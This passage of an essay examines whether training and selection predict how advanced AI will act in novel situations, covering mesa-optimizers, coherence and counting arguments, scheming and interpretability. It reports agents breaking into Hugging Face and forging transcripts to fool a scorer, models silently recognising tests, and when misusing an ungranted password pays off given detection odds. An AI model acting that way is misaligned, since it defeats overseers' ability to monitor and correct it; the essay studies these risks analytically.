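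Agents that violate the assumption may still have learned a lot about their environment. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, yet the transition probabilities recovered from them were accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, and shows that fewer goals are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that regret be low on average. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but an agent can meet it and still be badly wrong about a few transitions if it does well on the rest. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between two states if none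 of its goals depend on the difference.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, which is its biggest limitation for predictions about novel situations. If someone oils the door, the robot's earlier successes do not guarantee anything about how it will behave. Richens and colleagues show that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If two lamps on a control panel always come on together, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing that a certain button turns on both. Once somebody cuts a wire, it also needs to know whether the first lamp's circuit powers the second.

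The theorem shows that an agent's behavior contains a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, because a long list of habits could contain the same information.

### Planners

If a lunch cart's owner calculates the expected profit from each batch size every morning, the owner can include a new tax in the calculation and make 70 sandwiches on the first taxed day, even though no cart has ever traded under the tax. "Maximizes profit" literally describes what this owner does, so Friedman's prediction follows without any further selection.

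Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. If training produces a neural network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*.

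"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a reason to expect training to produce planners when the selecting environment is varied enough. Suppose training can do 1,000 units of work on improving a network's behavior. If there are *N* kinds of situation and each needs completely different behavior, each kind gets 1,000/*N* units. Training can instead use 600 units to build a planner, which then does 10 units of work in whatever situation it meets.

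| Kinds of situation | Work per situation, habits only | Work per situation, with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4 |

With these made-up numbers, the planner is worth building once there are more than 60 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues call their version a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so one habit can work in many. Training also changes a network in small steps, and it may never produce a planner if a partly built one is no better than none. Rewarding quick answers should also favor habits, because searching takes time.

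Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The first comes from training a simple program, called a probe, to predict a future output from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that output, though the network may not use it. The second comes from altering the activity and seeing whether the output changes, which tests whether the network uses the information.

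*Where's the Plan?* reports evidence from the internal mechanisms of a chess-playing network that suggests it learned to look ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions similar research on block-moving games and on poems. In the poem research, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active before it began the line that would end with one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

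These results show fairly directly that some networks represent a later outcome and use it to choose earlier steps. They are weaker evidence for optimizers as Hubinger and colleagues defined them, because an optimizer must also compare alternatives according to an objective. Chess and rhyme are also familiar tasks for these networks. Researchers could test whether internal planning helps in novel situations by disabling the mechanism they found and checking whether performance falls more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

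Even if we know that an agent plans perfectly, we may not know what goal it plans for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent in mazes where every door is red, and rewarding it for reaching a door. The training could produce an agent that plans routes to doors or one that plans routes to red things, and either would earn full reward. If we then put each agent in a new maze with a blue door 12 steps away and a red crate 20 steps away, the first goes to the door and the second goes to the crate. Both find the shortest route through corridors they have never seen, and both would find a detour if we blocked it.

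Someone who knew only that the agent plans well could predict that it will not get stuck or wander about, but not where it will go. Giving the agent more computing power would not make its destination easier to predict, since the agent that seeks red things would only find its way to the crate faster. Goal misgeneralization can happen this way in a planner, which still plans well but toward a goal we did not intend. If we learn the goal in some other way, the planner is much easier to predict than a collection of habits, because we can work out the best route to the goal ourselves.

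Such predictions also require the planner to have accurate information about the new situation. If the maze contains a door that locks behind anyone who passes through, and the agent has only met ordinary doors, it may plan well and still choose a route that traps it.

### Selection after the change

If selection will soon replace the present survivors, we may not need to predict what they will do. Replacement requires that suitable variants exist, that the new conditions last long enough for those variants to spread, and that the population survives in the meantime.

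Suppose conditions change, and 1 percent of a population already has a variant that now multiplies 10 percent faster per generation than the rest. For the variant to reach 99 percent, its ratio to the others must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations.

| Organism | Time per generation | Time for the better variant to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
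| Fast-growing bacterium | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| Fruit fly | 2 weeks | 3.7 years |
| Human | 25 years | 2,400 years |

If the new conditions last for ten years, we can expect the bacteria and the flies to adapt in this way, but not the humans. A larger advantage speeds up adaptation, so a variant that multiplies twice as fast as the others would need only 13 generations.

If no suitable variant exists yet, the population cannot adapt until one arises, and earlier selection affects how long this takes. Kouvaris and colleagues gave their simulated creatures 2,500 generations to reach the best body for each of eight environments, keeping the network fixed so that only the starting traits could evolve. Creatures whose networks had evolved under selection that also favored few connections adapted fastest. Networks from the other conditions could not produce the best body for one of the eight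 environments, so more time would not have helped there.

Firms can copy a successful competitor within months, though the British power companies took years to settle on stable bids. Developers can retrain a neural network even faster. Wang and colleagues needed only 35 training steps to remove nearly all the general misconduct from their altered version of GPT-4o, but they knew what was wrong with it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a planner can adjust to a novel situation immediately, whereas training can correct the planner only afterwards, once developers have noticed the failure.

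Richens and colleagues argue that the environment also limits how fast an agent can learn. If the agent cannot learn in advance how some part of the world works, it must learn by acting there and waiting for the results. A program can play a simulated game thousands of times in an hour, but a company that wants to know whether a new policy makes customers renew their annual contracts has to wait a year, however quickly it can analyze the results.

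Faster correction also cannot prevent the first failure. This matters less when failures are spread out, like droughts that hit different fields in different years, because people can learn what to fix from the first few. But if the first failure affects everyone, correction comes too late to protect anyone from it.

Suppose a country's whole population lives below one large dam. The dam's floodgate has opened every week for 30 years, but there has never been a major flood. A gate that jams only in major floods would have the same record as a sound one. If the gate jams when the flood comes, the failure reveals the fault, but nobody is left to replace the gate, however quickly engineers could have done it.

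The engineers can prepare only by testing the gate before the flood, for example by raising the pressure on it artificially. This adds something like the flood to the conditions the gate has to withstand. How much they learn depends on how realistic the test is. A test with clean water would not reveal that the gate jams when uprooted trees float into it.

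## What this means for arguments that advanced AI will be catastrophic

Many people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe have an event like the flood in mind. They expect that an AI system will at some point be able, for the first time, to take power from people and keep it, and that nobody will be able to correct the system afterwards. One well-known argument predicts what the system will do then from how training and competition have shaped it. This is a selection argument, and it has the same weakness as Friedman's argument about firms.

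### The argument in steps

An action's *expected utility* is the sum of the values an agent places on the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If an agent values a finished report at 10 and an unfinished one at 0, a method that finishes the report 90 percent of the time has an expected utility of 9. An *expected-utility maximizer* always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

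1. Training and competition remove AI systems that waste things like money, time and computing power.
2. A system that never wastes anything it values behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore behave as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Such a maximizer can usually get more of whatever it values if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it will take power when it can.
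5. Advanced AI systems will therefore take power when they can.

Few writers rely on these steps alone, but many have used them as part of a longer argument. The third step doesn't follow from the first, because selection removes waste that occurs during training, and the third step is about behavior everywhere. Developers have not selected AI systems by having them try to seize a country. Two systems could therefore have identical training records even if only one of them would take power, just as Winter's two kinds of firm had identical records at a price of $10.

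This doesn't make the conclusion false. Someone who believes it needs a reason other than the training record.

### Whether a chance to take power is still a novel situation

Developers now train agents on long tasks with real software, and some of these tasks offer small amounts of power. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and finds a password that nobody gave it. Using the password raises its chance of success from 80 to 90 percent. The developer notices misuse with probability *d* and deducts 2 points. On average, using the password changes the agent's score by

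0.1 − 2*d*

Training favors using the password if *d*, the chance of getting caught, is below 5 percent, and leaving it alone if *d* is higher. A developer who catches 20 percent of misuse will tend to get agents that leave passwords alone. But these agents could be following a rule never to use access that nobody granted, or a rule to use it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5 percent. The two rules lead to different behavior only when the agent is nearly certain to get away with it, and a real chance to take power would be such a case.

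The developer can separate the rules by adding tasks in which nobody seems to be watching but somebody is. This brings something like the missing situation into training, as the regret-based methods did for the mouse and its cheese. It works as long as the agent cannot tell these tasks from ones that really are unwatched.

AI agents have already exploited some opportunities that nobody meant to give them. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, by the blogger James Henry (2026), reviews METR's findings about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents researched how to forge, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small.

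So gaining access and evading oversight are no longer novel for such agents. A takeover could be a new combination of familiar parts, and an agent that handles the parts separately may well combine them. But the agents in July were apparently seeking information about their scores. Their conduct gives much less reason to expect them to try to hold power for years against people trying to take it back.

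### The dispute over coherence

The second step of the argument relies on *coherence arguments*. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Someone can trade its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving the agent with the fruit it started with and three cents less. An agent that ranks the fruits consistently cannot lose money this way.

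Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that such reasoning rules out no behavior at all. For any agent, we can write a utility function over complete histories that equals 1 if the agent always does what it would in fact do and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function even if it is a robot that only twitches. By the same construction, both of Winter's firms maximize expected utility, the full-cost firm by closing at $8 and the other by staying open.

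Defenders of the argument reply that training would never produce preferences like these, because developers grade agents on results and an agent that twitches or goes in circles gets a low grade. This is a good reply, but it adds the premise that the agent cares about results. Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but pointed out that this is a fact about developers rather than a consequence of a theorem. An agent can also care about results only within a narrow domain. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without trying to acquire a second computer.

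Ronny Fernandez suggested a more practical test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019): something's behavior will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea to model it as a maximizer. Such a model is useful when a short utility function predicts a lot of behavior. It is useless for the twitching robot because we would have to know every twitch before we could write down the robot's utility function. If a function fits an AI system's past behavior, we would still need to find out whether it also fits the system's behavior in new situations.

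In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) objected that Shah had considered only what is logically possible. Coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what it actually prefers, not on what an observer could claim it prefers. In her example, an AI assistant buys a customer a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The customer now pays $6 for about what $5 bought before. The assistant may just like that sequence of purchases, but if it values the customer's money, then the assistant, its maker and the customer all have a reason to correct it. The correction will probably make the assistant thriftier, rather than turn it into something like the twitching robot in Shah's example.

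Grace therefore expects a force toward goal-directed behavior, but she doesn't know how strong it is, and she notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The force depends on someone noticing the waste. An assistant that buys memberships every week will soon reveal that its preferences about gyms are inconsistent, but inconsistent preferences about running a country cause no waste until it has the chance to run one. An agent that reflected on its own preferences might find and remove such conflicts in advance. We would then be predicting its behavior from how it reasons, and selection would add little to the prediction.

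Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), attacked the second step more directly. The theorem that writers on AI cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem is not about waste, so one still has to show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose something for nothing. Thornley argues that nobody has shown this for *completeness*, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

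Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Someone who was exactly indifferent would take the egg and the dollar. An agent with a preferential gap might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album and wastes nothing, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

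So the second step does not follow from the theorem. Training could still push agents toward complete preferences, because a numerical reward ranks every outcome it scores. If the reward counts dollars, an agent that ignores an extra dollar will score lower. This pressure applies only to choices that come up in training. Preferential gaps also do not make an agent safe, since an agent could have a gap between eggs and albums and still prefer controlling the power grid to not controlling it.

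### Selection without anyone trying

A related argument is that we should expect trouble even if no AI system has goals of its own. *Unconscious Economics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that incentives can work without anybody responding to them on purpose. If a video site pays by the view, creators whose titles are naturally a bit sensational will earn more and gain influence. The site fills with sensational titles even if no creator changes their style. In the discussion that followed, a reviewer argued that selection during training could likewise push an AI system to misbehave just as a goal-directed one would, even if developers had kept it from planning.

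Viewers test creators' titles millions of times a day, so selection can explain which titles survive, as it does for wages in Alchian's argument. But selection gives no reason to expect the same creators to find the best response on the first day of a new payment scheme. A system without a planner would be similarly unprepared for its first real chance to take power.

But selection can continue after training ends. Suppose thousands of companies use AI purchasing agents and renew whichever save the most money. Agents that happen to collect more permissions may do slightly better, so companies renew them and their permissions accumulate. After some years, people might find it very hard to take the permissions back, even though no agent planned to keep them. Each small step happens in the environment that is doing the selecting, so the limit on what selection can explain does little to weaken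 this forecast. However, the loss of control would be gradual, which would give companies time to notice what they are rewarding and change it.

### Arguments that begin with an agent's goals

An AI that plans could work out that power would help it reach its goals, even if it never had a chance to gain power in training. An argument that assumes such a planner therefore avoids the gap in the numbered steps, but it needs evidence that the planner exists and evidence of what its goals are. Power would be of little use to an agent that only wants to finish today's report.

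Training records are weak evidence of which motives an advanced AI will have. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) observe in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that people have predicted very different motives for advanced AI, each on the grounds that an AI with that motive would do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the assumptions that make a pure reward-seeker plausible also make several related motives plausible. The table shows how four motives could lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior afterward.

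| What the agent is after | In training | If it could seize the scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task as the user meant it | Does the task | Leaves the system alone |
| A high score | Does the task | Seizes it and raises its score |
| Staying in use after training | Does the task | Seizes it if that helps it stay in use |
| A distant goal, such as building more factories | Does the task so that developers keep it | Seizes it if that helps with the factories |

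A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives.

Some of the best-known arguments for catastrophe accept that we cannot choose among such rows by looking at training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) predicts that capable systems will learn internal goals that differ from the intended ones and apply beyond the training tasks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that developers will not get the goals they train for. Winter's objection supports these arguments, because one of their premises is that goals fail to carry over.

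These arguments also need capability to carry over to unfamiliar conditions. An agent that pursues a strange goal but becomes confused in those conditions, like the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down, is much less dangerous. The usual defense is that experience corrects mistakes about facts but not mistakes about goals. An agent that misjudges how a lock works finds out when the door stays shut, but nothing about the lock shows whether it is trying to open the right door.

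This seems right, and it is the best reason to expect the two to diverge. But an agent can learn only from mistakes it survives. An agent that has never deceived a whole government may need several attempts, and the first could alert everybody. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that can practice parts of the task in private, or reason well enough to need very little practice.

### The evolution analogy

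Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with natural selection. In their example, ancestors who liked sweet food got more calories, and their descendants have invented sweeteners that contain none. As with contraception, people can now satisfy an evolved desire without the effect that led to its selection. Someone who had watched early humans forage could hardly have predicted the sweeteners.

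Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the comparison with evolution misdescribes how people got their preferences. Evolution shaped adult preferences only indirectly, through genes that build a brain with certain built-in rewards, and the brain then learns from experience. Selection acts roughly once in a 25-year generation, while a person spends about 500 million waking seconds learning. People like ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. Pope considers this an ordinary result of training on new data, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

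This is a strong objection to treating evolution as a close model of AI training, which shapes behavior in much finer detail. Even Steven Byrnes, who argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that technical alignment is hard, lists the evolution analogy among his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that selection shaped our built-in rewards in a world where sweetness meant calories, and those rewards still respond to sweetness when the calories are missing. Finer corrections would not have helped, because no ancestor ever tasted a sweetener without calories. The coin and cheese experiments also show goals failing to carry over in artificial agents, so the argument doesn't depend on evolution. But the evolutionary analogy can't show how often goals fail to carry over, because it is a single case, and a mixed one, since most parents still care a great deal about their children.

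### Counting possible goals

*Scheming* means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses an argument based on the number of goals that could lead an AI to scheme. Almost any long-term goal could, whereas only a few goals would make an AI behave well because it shares its developers' aims. If training only checks behavior, it might therefore seem more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gave the argument some weight and put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for sufficiently advanced AI trained with ordinary methods.

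Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 new photographs as cats or dogs, and nearly all of them get about half the photographs right. A network that fits its training photographs could in principle produce any of these labelings, so if we went by counting, we would expect it to do no better than chance. Real networks get most of the photographs right. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so we can infer very little from the number of solutions of each kind.

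The objection defeats any count that treats all goals as equally likely, for the same reason that changing the errors changed the result of the ultimatum simulations. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because the new photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, where we would expect training to work. The copies of BERT also scored alike on ordinary sentence pairs, but very differently on swapped ones. To predict whether an AI will scheme, we need to know which goals the training method favors. Belrose and Pope showed that we can't learn this by counting goals, but optimists who rely on inductive bias need to know it too.

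### Grace's counterarguments

Grace also criticized the case for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that "goal-directed" covers a range, from systems that merely tend to get things done to ruthless maximizers. The danger comes mainly from the maximizers, but economic pressure may produce systems that merely tend to get things done.

Grace also doubted that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out one part of human values could make the future worthless. Grace pointed to image generators, which learned from examples what human faces look like and do not leave out the nose. One reply is that these programs produce typical faces. A program that searched for the image a face detector scores highest might well find something grotesque, because the search would lead it to images unlike any the detector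 was trained on. The strength of this reply depends on how hard an AI searches for extreme outcomes, which is again a question about mechanism.

Her comparison with corporations fits their history. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things no individual can. If powerful agents with somewhat wrong goals were enough for catastrophe, corporations should have caused one already. The best reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, and that a corporation cannot copy its best employee a million times overnight. Both differences are real, but the argument for catastrophe then depends mainly on them rather than on the general claim about goal-directed agents.

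### What tests can certify

The argument least affected by these objections is that an AI's good behavior in tests cannot guarantee good behavior when it matters most. This is not a prediction that an AI will seize power.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.03 percent of situations drawn from the same distribution. A real chance to take power comes from a different distribution, and nobody can safely include it in the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difference between the time before an AI could overpower people and the time after.

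The gap gets worse if a model can recognize tests. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognize a test, and a 90 percent chance that it always behaves well. The model then passes all 10,000 tests.

| Share of tests a bad model would recognize | Its chance of passing them all | Probability that the model is bad, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
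| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 99.99% | 37% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Enough tests will expose a model that is good but imperfect at spotting them, so testing is still well worth doing. We learn nothing from testing a model that spots every test, or a cautious one that treats every doubtful case as a test, though the cautious model would also pass up many real chances to misbehave.

Some models do recognize tests without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Its conduct in those cases is weaker evidence than it looks of how it would behave outside a test, though it would not necessarily have behaved worse without that belief.

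### Whether the limit weakens both forecasts equally

If selection does not determine how an AI behaves in novel situations, that undermines both "the AI was trained to be useful, so it will take power" and "the AI has always behaved well, so it won't". A training record is not evidence for either forecast, though the two forecasts differ in other ways.

For a particular system to take power, it has to have a goal that power would help with, notice its chance, act on it and succeed. If each step has a 50 percent probability given the ones before, the probability of all four is about 6 percent. Most ways of behaving oddly in a new situation are not takeovers, so not knowing how a system will behave there is not by itself a reason to expect one.

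A forecast of safety has to hold for every system on every occasion. If 50 systems each have an independent 6 percent chance of taking power, the probability that at least one does is about 95 percent. Real systems are far from independent, because developers use similar data and methods. If all 50 would act alike, the risk stays at 6 percent. Nobody knows where the actual risk falls between these extremes, and the figure of 50 percent for each condition is also made up.

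The practical consequences depend on the burden of proof. A regulator that requires evidence of safety before a release can refuse approval because a clean test record isn't sufficient evidence. But if the regulator may intervene only on evidence of danger, the limit doesn't justify intervention, and it would need something like the July break-in or a finding about the system's internal workings.

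### Reading the mechanism

*Interpretability* researchers try to get such findings by studying *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it runs. For a long time, many of them hoped to explain whole networks in detail. A complete explanation could in principle account for a network's behavior in novel situations, which selection doesn't explain, just as knowing a firm's decision rule helps an economist work out what the firm would do in new conditions.

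Two leading teams have since narrowed their aims. Neel Nanda and colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Jack Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), and says the team now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to get, but the need for at least some understanding of models' internals is growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

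The method that found the unspoken beliefs about testing translates activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the method did better than agents without it.

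The translator is also a product of selection, and its training rewards rebuilding activations accurately, not describing them correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative during training, and they checked important findings by other means. But a translator that has worked on ordinary activations could still fail on whatever a model computes when it first has a real chance to take power. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools of this kind, though according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

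Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked hopelessly tangled mainly because of fixable flaws in their design and in the tools used to study them. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers will know much more about a network's individual parts, but they will still have to work out how billions of parts act together in novel situations.

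Investigators also need access to the model. Henry points out that those who studied the Hugging Face break-in worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations during the incident, and METR could not query the model afterwards. OpenAI was not running its monitoring of written reasoning at the time. The company believes this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

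In a more direct experiment, researchers could find the activity inside the model that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, they will have learned something about how it behaves outside tests without giving it any real power. If it doesn't, the model might be trustworthy, or they might have suppressed the wrong activity.
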